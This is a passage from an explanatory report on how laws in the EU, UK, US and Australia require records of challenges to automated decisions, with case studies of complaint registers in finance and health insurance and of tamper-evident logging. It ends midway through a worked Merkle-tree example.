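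EU data protection law allows such holds. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure does not cover data that someone needs for a legal claim. Article 18 lets a person who needs data for a legal claim require an organisation to keep it when it would otherwise be deleted. The organisation may then store the data but do little else with it. Dolan could have asked for this himself on 2 June, but few challengers will know that a log exists, let alone when it will be deleted.

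In California, once an employer knows that someone has filed a discrimination complaint against it with the state, it must already preserve all relevant records until the complaint and any appeals are over. A challenge made only to the employer does not trigger this duty, so the duty would not protect a log that expires during internal review.

A hold can preserve only records that still exist when it starts. If Dolan had made his challenge in month seven, the group would have had no records left to mark. The normal retention period therefore has to be at least as long as the time people have to make a challenge, and the hold then covers the time it takes to resolve. Seattle's rules meet this condition because the three-year retention period for files is longer than the 90-day window for challenges. The GDPR sets no deadline for challenges, which makes it harder to choose a retention period,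 but an organisation could reasonably use the period in which people can sue over the decision.

Holds also skew the records towards challenged rejections. Unchallenged rejections don't trigger a hold, so by the autumn the hotel group would have full records of the applicants who objected and none of the others. A regulator needs to count both groups to calculate a challenge rate. The hotel group can avoid this problem by keeping a short record of every rejection, without the name or CV, for longer.

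### What the GDPR expects an organisation to prove

The GDPR applies to far more systems than the AI Act and is already in force, but it does not specify what a record of a challenge should contain. Article 5(2) makes an organisation responsible for complying with the regulation's principles, including fairness and accuracy, and for being able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 also requires the organisation to take measures, in proportion to the risk, to ensure and demonstrate compliance with the whole regulation.

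The right to contest an automated decision is part of that regulation, so these two articles apply to challenges even though they don't mention them. Kos's bank has to be able to show that a person intervened and that Kos could express her point of view. If it has no record of anyone reading her letter, it will struggle to show that a person intervened, even if someone did read it.

The regulation does not specify how much evidence is enough. One bank might keep all the fields in Kos's table and another only the dates of the challenge and the reply, and both could argue that they had demonstrated compliance. Article 30 requires most organisations to keep a register of their data processing, but the register describes purposes and categories of data, not individual cases. The GDPR also sets no minimum retention period. Its general rule is that an organisation may keep data about identifiable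 people no longer than the purpose of the processing requires.

### The UK's complaints duty

The UK kept the accountability principle and added a duty to handle complaints, which came into force on 19 June 2026. Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken data protection law in handling their data can complain to it directly. The organisation must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and investigate and respond without undue delay, according to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*. People dissatisfied with the outcome can go to the ICO, which expects many more of these cases than before. The section that creates the duty does not require a register of complaints, but without one an organisation would find it hard to prove that it met the 30-day limit.

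The duty covers only some challenges to AI decisions. It would cover Kos's challenge, because the bank used inaccurate data about her. A borrower who accepts that every figure was right but thinks the score was too harsh would have to rely on the separate right to contest an automated decision. Many people will raise both points in one letter, and if the privacy team and the lending team each log their half, neither record will be complete unless a shared reference number links them.

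Parliament also gave ministers the power to make organisations tell the ICO how many complaints they receive. Ministers had not used it by June 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 and the new right*. These reports would be of limited use for judging fairness, because the power covers only the number of complaints, not their outcomes.

The ICO may issue more specific rules. Erskine-Fox notes that its consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions ran until 29 May 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which would be a natural place for a standard list of records.

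### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is closer to Seattle's law. It protects couriers, drivers and others who find work through digital platforms, including many who are self-employed. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority and training to explain it.

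A worker can also ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must give a precise and adequately substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Workers who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries do not have this right of review, because that regulation has its own complaint procedure.

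A platform that follows these steps will have a dated statement of reasons, a dated request and a reply that deals with the worker's points. But the directive does not require the platform to put these documents in one file, keep them for any particular time or record what the reviewer looked at.

Platforms must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect their workers at least every two years. They must involve workers' representatives, and national authorities can ask for the results. To do this well, a platform would start with the challenges workers have made, since these show where workers think the system goes wrong. The directive doesn't require this, so a platform could base the evaluation on average pay and hours instead.

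Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Each state chooses how to achieve the result. It could add a compliance file like Seattle's or leave record-keeping to the GDPR, so a courier's chances of finding the file a year later may depend on the country.

### California and Colorado

New rules on automated decisions start in both states on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds that California's rules cover fewer systems. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households, and only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

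California's rules do not apply if a person took a real part in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A business that relies on this to stay outside the rules will need evidence of what its staff did in making the original decision.

A business covered by the rules must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. An exception applies to some hiring and admissions tools that only assess a person's ability to perform and do not unlawfully discriminate. DLA Piper (2026) contrasts this with Colorado, which gives people a broader right to human review but no right to opt out.

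California's general privacy regulations require a business to keep records of consumers' requests and its responses for at least 24 months. The business may use a simple log that lists the date, nature and manner of each request, the date and nature of the response, and the grounds for any refusal. An appeal to a human reviewer appears to count as such a request. If so, California requires a basic log of challenges, but the listed fields don't include the evidence or the reviewer's authority.

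California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep applications, personnel records, selection criteria and data from automated decision systems for four years. For a rejected applicant like Dolan, this would preserve the inputs that the AI Act allows an employer to delete after six months.

Colorado's law replaces an earlier AI act that never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the earlier act, and a federal court suspended its enforcement in April 2026. According to the National Law Review, the replacement removes the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were central to that case. The new law applies to organisations of any size and covers systems that only influence a decision, if their output is more than a minor factor and affects the result.

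Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person refused a loan, job, home or benefit in this way can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained to do the review, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

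An organisation must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision. This includes records of challenges, because the same law gives people the right to human review. But the law's examples of records are version numbers, changelogs and documentation of changes that reduce risk. A company that followed only these examples would keep a good history of its software and possibly nothing about its reviewers. Because the three years start with the decision, the records could also be deleted before a review requested near the end of that period is finished. The law doesn't require organisations to keep records longer while a review is pending.

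Regulations could make the duty more precise. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a first draft on 11 August. The draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) would entitle people to explain what they contest and send evidence. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer would not be allowed to use automated decision-making technology in the review.

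Under the draft, an organisation that refuses to review a challenge because a review would be commercially unreasonable must also prove this with "specific evidence", such as the cost of the review or the shortage of qualified reviewers. It would therefore need a record of each refusal and the reasons for it. Few complaint registers would include these cases, because no review took place.

The department revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, so these details may change. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies will see the final rules only shortly before the rules apply, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The department has replied that the attorney general will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"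 while companies adjust. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a company that merely keeps poor records faces little risk of enforcement at first.

### The case for keeping less

To contest a decision, people may have to send medical reports, payslips, benefit letters or an account of a divorce, and a complete challenge file contains all of this. The same file that proves the review was fair can embarrass them if it leaks, and the risk lasts as long as the organisation keeps the file. This is why the GDPR limits how long organisations can store personal data, and an organisation cannot exceed that limit just because a regulator might one day find the file useful.

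The Colorado draft shows how privacy rules can work against record-keeping. It lets an organisation process documents sent with a correction request only to consider whether the data are accurate. The Colorado Department of Law defines processing to include storage. On a strict reading, a bank could not keep Kos's letter as evidence of how it handled her request, although the law requires it to keep proof of compliance for three years. It could keep a description of the letter with the date and result, but then nobody could check whether the reviewer had understood the letter.

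The draft's rule on identity checks is easier to reconcile with a good log. The organisation must delete data it collected to verify someone's identity as soon as practical after reviewing the request. The log only needs to record that the check took place and that the person passed, so the organisation doesn't need to keep a copy of a passport.

The bank could resolve much of the conflict by keeping different parts of the file for different periods. It could keep Kos's letter until her time for further appeals has run out and then delete it. It could keep the dates, grounds, outcome and cause of the error for several years under a code instead of her name. A regulator would have to examine individual letters before they were deleted but could study patterns for much longer. Coded data are still personal data as long as the bank can link them to Kos, so it would need to justify the longer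 period too.

Deleting records does little to prevent retaliation, which can happen while the file is still open. A courier who contests a suspension may fear getting worse jobs afterwards, and a borrower may suspect that the bank will hold a complaint against her next time. The Colorado draft prohibits retaliation against people who use their rights and requires organisations to protect reviewers from it too. Zweifel-Keegan reports that California's notices must tell people that retaliation is prohibited. The Platform Work Directive also protects workers from adverse treatment for asserting their rights.

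Such bans are easier to enforce if the people and systems that make new decisions cannot see the challenge log. For example, if a bank trains its next scoring model on complete customer records, the model could learn to treat a past complaint as a sign of risk, even if nobody at the bank intended it.

A record of who has opened the file gives further protection, but it raises the question of who may see that record. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in Pankki S (case C-579/21) in June 2023. A man who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that its staff had looked at his customer data in late 2013. He asked who had looked at it, when and why. The bank explained that it had been investigating a possible conflict of interest, because a debtor in another customer's case shared his surname, but it refused to name the employees.

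The Court ruled that the GDPR's right of access covers the dates and purposes of such consultations, but generally not the names of employees who acted under the bank's authority and on its instructions. A person can obtain the names only if they are essential for exercising his rights effectively, and the employees' rights and freedoms must also be taken into account.

By the same reasoning, Kos could find out when staff opened her file and for what purpose. If the record showed that someone opened it on 30 March to re-run the score, but that nobody opened it to read her letter, she would have strong evidence that the letter went unread, without knowing who employee 3317 is. She might have a claim to the name if she had good reason to suspect a personal grudge. If she only wanted to know whether the reviewer had taken part in the original decision, the bank could tell her the reviewer's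 role.

### The duties compared

The retention periods below are the ones in each law, and a hold or another statute can extend them.

| Duty | Content | Retention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6); from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Automatic log of the system's operation | At least six months; financial institutions follow financial services law | Nothing about the challenge; may expire during it |
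| AI Act, Article 18; same start date | Provider's documents about the system | Ten years from when the system went on the market | No individual decisions |
| AI Act, Article 27; same start date | Rights assessment, including complaint arrangements | No period in the article | Describes the procedure, not its use or results |
| GDPR, Articles 5(2) and 24 | Whatever demonstrates compliance, including with the right to contest | No minimum; no longer than necessary | No standard fields |
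| UK complaints duty; in force since 19 June 2026 | Acknowledgement, investigation and response | No specific period | No required register; power to demand complaint numbers unused by June 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive; transposition due 2 December 2026 | Written reasons and reply to a request for review | No specific period; national law may add one | No single file and no record of what the reviewer considered |
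| California privacy rules; automated decisions from 1 January 2027 | Requests, responses and grounds for refusal | At least 24 months | Evidence and reviewer's authority missing |
| California employment rules | Applications, selection criteria and automated decision data | Four years | Hold starts only with a complaint to the state |
| Colorado SB 26-189; from 1 January 2027 | Records needed to demonstrate compliance, including with human review | At least three years from the decision | Examples concern software; no hold for late challenges |

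## Complaint registers in finance and health insurance

Regulators made banks and insurers keep complaint registers decades before the first AI law. The duty generally applies whether a clerk or a program made the decision. Because these registers are old, their faults are well known, and some regulators have found ways to correct them.

### What British firms record and report

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the UK. Its *DISP 1.9 Complaints record rule* requires a firm to record each complaint and the measures it takes to resolve it. The firm must keep the record for three years, or five for complaints about certain investment funds. The period starts when the firm receives the complaint, so records of late challenges are kept as long as records of early ones, which Colorado's law does not ensure. But the rule does not specify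 which fields the record must contain, so Kos's bank could have complied by writing "score re-run, refusal upheld", without mentioning her letter.

Under the FCA's definition, a complaint can be oral or written, justified or not, as long as the customer alleges financial loss, distress or inconvenience. Firms report complaint data to the FCA, most of them twice a year, including how many complaints they received, how quickly they closed them, how many they upheld and how much they paid in redress.

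For years, firms could leave out from their complaint reports any complaint they settled by the end of the next business day. The FCA then extended the time for settling a complaint under a simpler procedure to three business days. Comsure's *FCA policy statement on improving complaints handling* notes that the FCA also made firms report every complaint, including those settled within that time. The change took effect on 30 June 2016, according to Blake Morgan's *The FCA finalises rules on complaints handling*.

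The FCA's *Aggregate complaints data 2025 H2* (2026) shows that firms closed 1.72 million complaints in the second half of 2025, 44.77% of them (about 770,000) within three days. This indicates how many complaints a register of only slower disputes would miss.

Firms upheld (agreed with) 55.54% of the complaints they closed. They paid £30 million, about 13% of all redress, on complaints they had not upheld. Some of this was presumably goodwill money. A firm may be following the rules when it pays a customer and records the complaint as "not upheld", but a reader who sees only the uphold rate could assume that the customer got nothing.

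Some complaints never appear in the return. Respondents to the consultation behind the FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025) asked when a firm may submit a "nil return", a declaration that it had no complaints. One example was a firm that resolves informal complaints without formally logging them. The FCA replied that its existing guidance was clear and that the new online form would include prompts. The definition of a complaint covers objections made by phone, but the employee who takes the call has to recognise the complaint and log it.

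Totals are also hard to check, because a regulator that receives only totals from a firm has no individual entries in which to look for a mistake. The FCA's *Firm complaints data 2025 H2*, published in April 2026, put new complaints at 1.87 million, and the trade press reported a small increase. On 15 May the FCA cut the figure to 1.74 million, mainly because of an anomaly in one firm's return. The figure for insurance and protection products was corrected from 790,329 to 665,370. On the FCA's own totals, complaints had fallen by nearly 5%, although its page still gives the decrease as 0.4%.

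### What the public can see

The FCA's *Complaints data* page names the roughly 290 firms that report at least 500 complaints in six months or 1,000 in a year. These firms account for about 98% of all reported complaints and must also publish their figures on their own websites. More than 3,000 firms report at least one complaint, so most appear only in the market totals. A small lender that treats a large share of its customers badly can stay below the threshold.

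The FCA compares firms of different sizes by the number of complaints per product. In the second half of 2025, there were 3.7 complaints for every thousand current accounts. This rate is suitable for existing account holders, but it doesn't measure how often applicants challenge refusals, because a refused applicant has no account to count.

A new return will replace five existing ones for complaints from 1 January 2027. Firms will report for fixed half-years, and each legal entity will report separately instead of as part of a group. Separate reporting will make it easier for the FCA to find the company responsible, but it may reduce what the public sees. If three lenders in one group each have 300 complaints, their combined total is above the publication threshold, but each lender's own total is below it. The FCA accepts that it may publish less as a result, and points out that it can combine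 the figures for its own use.

Firms will also have to count complaints from customers they have identified as vulnerable, for example because of illness or bereavement. A second count covers complaints that a firm failed to respond to the vulnerability itself. The FCA gives the example of a customer with early-stage dementia who complains about overly complex language. The FCA will not publish these figures. The figures cover complaints opened and closed, so they could show whether vulnerable customers are complaining, but not whether their complaints succeed less often than other customers' complaints. None of the main changes the FCA lists concerns whether software made the decision.

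### The ombudsman's uphold rates

A customer who is unhappy with the firm's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. It publishes the number and outcomes of cases about each larger firm. Its *Half-yearly complaints data H1 2025* covers 245 firms that each had at least 30 new and 30 resolved cases. The ombudsman upheld 32% of the complaints it resolved in that half-year.

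The firms include credit reference agencies, which are behind many mistaken refusals. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Half-yearly complaints data H2 2025*, which covers the nine months to the end of March 2026, lists 185 new cases about Experian, 167 about TransUnion and 146 about Equifax. A regulator looking into confused identities could start with these cases, although the figures don't show how many involved that problem.

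"Upheld" means that the ombudsman closed the case with a change in outcome in the complainant's favour. When a firm settles a case proactively, the ombudsman records it separately and does not count it towards the firm's uphold rate. This gives firms a good reason to settle early, which often helps the customer. But a firm could also lower its published rate without improving its original decisions, by settling the cases it expects to lose and letting the ombudsman decide the rest.

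An individual firm's uphold rate can also rest on few cases. Insurance Times' *Brokers and insurers feature in top five* reported that the ombudsman upheld 75% of complaints against One Insurance in the first half of 2016, up from 42% a year earlier. The company had only 63 new complaints in the later period and 40 in the earlier one. An increase that large is a reason to review the files, but it does not measure precisely how much worse the company had become.

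The overall uphold rate depends on which disputes reach the ombudsman. In April to June 2026 it was 26%, or 30% without cases about commission on car loans, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*. The ombudsman could resolve only some of the car loan cases while legal challenges continued, and it upheld none of the ones it resolved.

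Fees also affect the number of cases. Professional representatives, such as claims companies, now pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). Representatives of all kinds, including friends and relatives, brought 45% of cases in April to June 2025 and 10% a year later. The end of the wave of car loan cases probably explains part of the drop. A fall in cases after a fee change is poor evidence that firms are treating customers better.

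The internal and external figures will also cover different months. The FCA chose calendar half-years partly to align its reporting with the ombudsman's data, but the ombudsman has since moved to half-years that start in April and October. Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026) reports that the ombudsman said its figures for April to September 2026, which include 110,500 new complaints, are not comparable with earlier releases. Without a shared case reference like the one in Kos's record, nobody can tell from the two sets of totals how often the ombudsman disagrees with a particular bank.

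### One row per complaint in Australia

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) requires financial firms to send it a data file every six months on their internal dispute resolution, the Australian term for internal review. The file has one row per complaint, with an identifier, dates, the product, the issue and the outcome. It must include complaints that the firm resolves at first contact.

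With these rows, ASIC can calculate the totals itself and look for duplicates, complaints recorded as closing before they opened, or a firm that resolves every case on the last permitted day. It can also count late answers, which Seattle cannot do from its percentiles.

The law lets ASIC publish figures for individual firms as well as for the industry. ASIC doesn't publish the rows for individual complaints, because they could identify people even without names. Like the British totals, the rows leave out complaints that nobody logged, and they don't show whether the reviewer read the evidence, since the outcome is recorded as a fixed code.

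### Credit records in the United States

In the US, one law would cover the bank that refused Kos and another would cover the agency that held the wrong debt.

Regulation B implements the ban on discrimination in lending. For 25 months after telling a consumer the result of an application, a lender must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice with the lender's reasons. The duty covers both approved and refused applications, whether or not anyone objects, so an examiner can compare the two groups. If the lender learns that an agency is investigating it for a violation, it must keep the records until the matter is over. This is like the retention hold in Marek Dolan's case, but it starts with the investigation instead of the customer's challenge.

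The regulation also requires the lender to keep any written statement by the applicant alleging a violation of the lending law. Kos's letter alleged no discrimination. It might count as information used to evaluate her application, but nobody at the bank opened it, so the bank could argue that it never used the letter and didn't have to keep it. Regulation B also gives her no right to an internal review, and lenders don't file regular complaint reports under it. Regulators see these files mainly when they examine the lender.

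The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives consumers a way to dispute a debt wrongly listed on their credit reports. The credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days, consider all the relevant information the consumer submits and pass it on to the company that reported the debt. The bureau must delete or correct information that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify, and tell the consumer the result in writing.

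Credit bureaus have reduced many disputes to standard codes and sent these to the company that supplied the data. A code for "not my account" leaves out most of what a letter from the telephone company would explain. In January 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over its handling of disputes after finding, among other failings, that it had ignored documents and evidence that consumers sent. A register that held only the date, code and result would have shown these disputes as investigated and closed.

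The CFPB also forwards certain complaints to the nationwide credit bureaus. They must review each one, report regularly to the CFPB on what they decided and did, and keep records showing that they did so. The CFPB has published complaints in a public database with the company's name and type of response. A debt dispute filed only with a credit bureau does not appear in that database.

### Insurers' registers and the AI evaluation tool

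States regulate most insurance in the US, and their regulators write model laws together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). A model law takes effect only in states that adopt it, and they often make changes when they do.

The NAIC's model law on unfair trade practices makes it an offence for an insurer not to keep a complete record of complaints received since its last examination. The record must give the total number of complaints and, for each one, the type of insurance, the nature of the complaint, how the insurer resolved it and how long this took. Linking the record to the last examination is sensible because the insurer must keep each entry until an examiner has had a chance to see it. If insurers had to keep entries for only two or three years, one that was examined every five years could delete some before the examiner arrived.

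The model law counts only written communications that primarily express a grievance. A policyholder who disputes a refused claim by phone is not in the register unless she also writes. The public sees even less, because the index that the NAIC publishes uses complaints made to state regulators and leaves out those made only to the insurer. The index compares an insurer's share of complaints with its share of premiums, so a score of 2 means twice as many complaints as its size would suggest.

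In 2026 the NAIC began to pilot an AI evaluation tool with a group of states. The tool is a set of questionnaires that regulators can use when they examine an insurer. They cover how extensively the insurer uses AI, how it governs these systems, what its high-risk systems do and what data they use. The questionnaires complement the complaint register, which was not designed to record whether software made a decision. For example, if an examiner learned from a questionnaire that a model had started to assess storm damage claims in May, they could compare complaints about such claims in the register from before and after that month. If each complaint entry also included a code for the system involved, the examiner could separate complaints about the model's decisions from complaints about those of human adjusters.

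### How a Medicare Advantage appeal moves by itself

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to run the plans. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the plan must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

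Suppose Doris Whelan, who is 78, breaks her hip and her plan refuses to let her move from the hospital to a rehabilitation clinic. The plan must send her a notice with its reasons. She, or her doctor on her behalf, has 65 days from the date of the notice to appeal. The plan must answer within 30 days, or within 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm her health or recovery. The reviewer must not have taken part in the first decision. If the plan refused because it considered the treatment medically unnecessary, the reviewer must be a physician with suitable expertise.

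If the plan refuses again, in whole or in part, it must send the case file to an independent reviewer under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Whelan doesn't have to request this. The plan must also forward the file if it misses its deadline, because the rules count a missed deadline as a refusal. If the independent reviewer rejects her appeal too, she can continue to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. The judge and the court hear only disputes that meet a minimum dollar amount.

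Under the same rule, Kos's bank would have had to send her file to the ombudsman on 30 March, about two weeks before she sent it herself. Many people in her position would have given up after the bank's reply. Automatic forwarding also lets the regulator check one set of records against another. If a plan reports that it upheld 1,000 refusals on appeal but the independent reviewer received only 700 files, the regulator can ask the plan to explain the missing 300.

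This check matters because plans can benefit from missing files. CMS has used the independent reviewer's data in its star ratings, the published quality scores that affect how much it pays a plan. A plan that failed to forward its late or doubtful cases could have scored higher than one that forwarded everything. CMS therefore began comparing the reviewer's data with its audit information and lowering the relevant scores of plans whose appeals data were incomplete.

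### Complete lists for the auditors

CMS also audits how the plans handle requests and appeals. The auditors first ask for a "universe", a complete list of the plan's cases of a particular type over a set period. Each row covers one case and gives the times when the request arrived, the plan decided and the patient was told. The plan normally has 15 business days to send the list.

The auditors check the dates in some rows against the plan's computer system. If the list is wrong, the plan must correct it, and if it can't produce an accurate list after three attempts, the auditors record that as a finding. They can then test every row for lateness, which needs no judgement. For questions that need judgement, such as whether a refusal was medically justified, they review a sample of files with the plan's staff.

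Because the auditors choose the sample from a full list, the plan cannot pick out its best files for them. The list also includes refused requests that nobody appealed. These far outnumber the appeals, and an audit limited to appeals would miss them.

The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2018 that CMS had cited 56% of the contracts it audited in 2015 for inappropriate denials and 45% for denial letters with incomplete or incorrect information. Such letters make it harder for patients to see what they should challenge. CMS does not choose contracts to audit purely at random, so these shares may not apply to all plans.

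### Millions of refusals, few appeals

Plans report their decisions and appeals to CMS each year. The health research organisation KFF analysed the data and found that plans decided nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

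This amounts to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Another 3.6 million refusals stood because nobody appealed. The 80.7% reversal rate doesn't show how many of those were mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and a doctor may add documents that were missing from the first request.

The Inspector General assessed unappealed refusals more directly in 2022, by reviewing a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Of the refused requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so the patients would probably have received the treatment under the government-run version of Medicare. This share is far below the reversal rate, but with millions of refusals a year it would still amount to several hundred thousand wrongly refused requests. The share may have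 changed since 2019, especially as insurers have used more software since then.

Since 31 March 2026, plans have had to publish the shares of prior authorisation requests that they approved, refused, and approved after an appeal, and how long they took to decide. Patients can use these figures to compare plans, but the figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest. They can also leave out refusals that the plan reverses informally. If Whelan's doctor phones the plan's doctor before the formal notice goes out and persuades them to approve the clinic, the plan may record a simple approval. This serves the patient well, but the plan has no record of an appeal from which to learn that its first assessment was wrong.

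### What would work outside a licensed industry

Several of these rules would apply to AI decisions with little change. An employer can log a challenge that it settles in a day, just as a bank can, and a platform can send a regulator one row per case. A regulator could ask either for a complete list of refusals and choose its own sample. Each row would also need to give the model version and whether a person took part in the decision, which Kos's record includes but the older registers do not.

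Automatic external review is harder to copy. Medicare can require it because CMS pays the plans, sets their terms and hires the independent reviewer. The UK's ombudsman has a similar tie to the firms it covers, which must fund it. Most countries have no independent body to receive the file of every rejected job applicant, and someone would have to fund one. A law could begin with decisions that are both serious and hard to undo, such as the loss of an account that a courier depends on for income.

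Even a simple return works only if the regulator knows who should send it. The FCA has a register of the firms it authorises, so it can chase a bank that sends nothing, and it would be suspicious if a large bank reported no complaints. No authority has a comparable list of every hotel group that uses software to sort job applications. If the group that rejected Dolan sent no return, the regulator could not tell whether it had received no challenges, had ignored the duty to report or did not use such a system. The regulator would first need a register of the organisations that use high-risk systems.

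## Protecting the log against alteration and omission

Banks and insurers write the registers that document their own conduct, a weakness that any challenge log shares. A regulator could require every field in Irena Kos's record and still be misled if the bank changed the entries a week before handing them over.

Before choosing a protection, engineers write a threat model, which describes who might attack the log and what powers they have. An outsider who breaks into the bank's network may want to delete the evidence of the break-in. An employee may want to change the record of their own work. When the ombudsman's decision arrives in June, for example, employee 3317 could add an entry dated 30 March claiming to have read Kos's letter and found it unconvincing. The bank itself is the hardest to guard against, because it owns the servers and employs the people with the passwords, so it can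 bypass controls that would stop an employee. Its managers could have the IT department delete the letter, or keep one challenge in fifty out of the log to improve the figures. A vendor that runs the software has much the same power.

### The Horizon accounts

In 2000, the UK's Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu, to keep its branches' accounts. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, were held responsible for any gap between the cash in the branch and Horizon's figures. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office used those figures to prosecute people for losses until 2013.

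Fujitsu's staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Some subpostmasters suspected that someone was changing their accounts from outside the branch. Bond Dickinson's *Rider*, a draft reply by the Post Office's solicitors, said it was "not possible" for anyone to log on to a branch terminal from elsewhere and edit transactions. It added that no subpostmaster in the Post Office's complaint scheme had been able to identify a transaction altered in this way. Subpostmasters could hardly have done so, because the evidence was on Fujitsu's computers.

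In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters against the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser held in the High Court that bugs in the Horizon accounting system had caused false discrepancies in branch accounts on numerous occasions. He also criticised Fujitsu for lacking logs that showed how its staff used their most powerful access rights. Fujitsu seems to have closed this gap only in about 2017. In many of the years Horizon was in use, the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts. To measure how often bugs had affected accounts, Fraser would have needed to know how many of these corrections resulted from bugs and how many corrections subpostmasters had successfully disputed, but nobody could supply those figures for most of that period.

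The Post Office depended on Fujitsu for technical information, which Fraser found was not always accurate. But the Post Office also chose not to investigate. In July 2016 its chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on one set of allegations, and a senior colleague called off the work the same day. The inquiry has since concluded that Post Office bosses "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was "always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Five more volumes of findings were still months away in July 2026, according to the inquiry chair's *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026).

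Bugs in Horizon produced wrong figures. Separately, because access logs were missing, nobody could rule out that someone had changed correct figures. The techniques below address only the second problem.

### Locks and write-once storage

The cheapest protection is to limit what each person can do. The bank can let reviewers add entries but not change or delete them, and put a team outside the lending department in charge of the log. Engineers call this separation of duties. Employee 3317 would then need a colleague's help to backdate an entry. A reviewer who makes a mistake adds a correction, and the original entry stays visible.

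Write-once storage blocks overwriting until a preset date. Optical discs did this physically. Many later products do it in software on ordinary hard disks, so an insider with full administrator rights and physical access to the disks may be able to bypass the block.

Neither measure stops the bank from copying the log to a new disk without Kos's letter and presenting that disk as the original. An outsider could not tell the two disks apart.

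### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line entry or a film. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

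In a hash chain, the software calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash. If the bank deletes entry 300, the hash at that position changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who saved hash 500 before the deletion can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches. If nobody outside the bank saved a hash, the bank can recalculate all the later hashes itself, and the new chain will show no sign of the deletion.

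*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes an early way to protect a log from an outside intruder. The logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to authenticate one entry, derives a new key from it by a calculation that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the noon key and can't read the morning's entries or change them without detection. But the scheme assumes that the machine followed this procedure until noon, and a bank that intended to cheat could have kept a copy of the first key.

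*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops that assumption and treats the organisation that keeps the log as untrusted from the start. The organisation must prove on demand that a particular entry is in the log, and that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. With a hash chain, the auditor has to work through every entry in between. Proving that one entry is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Crosby and Wallach cut this to 3 KB by arranging the hashes in a tree.

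### A Merkle tree by hand

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. Real hashes are too long to work with by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers and a toy rule that multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the products, and keeps the last two digits. The log has eight entries. Kos's letter is the third, with the hash 37.

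| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Entries | 14, 58, **37**, 81, 26, 63, 72, 45 |
| Pairs | 48, 78, 19, 31 |
| Halves | 90, 74 |
| Root | 88 |

The first pair, for example, gives 3 × 14 + 7 × 58 = 448, which leaves 48.

Kos has her letter, so she can calculate 37 herself, and she has the root, 88, from a source she trusts. To prove that the letter is in the log, the bank tells her its position and sends her the three hashes she lacks: 81, 48 and 74. She then calculates:

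- 3 × 37 + 7 × 81 = 678, which leaves 78;
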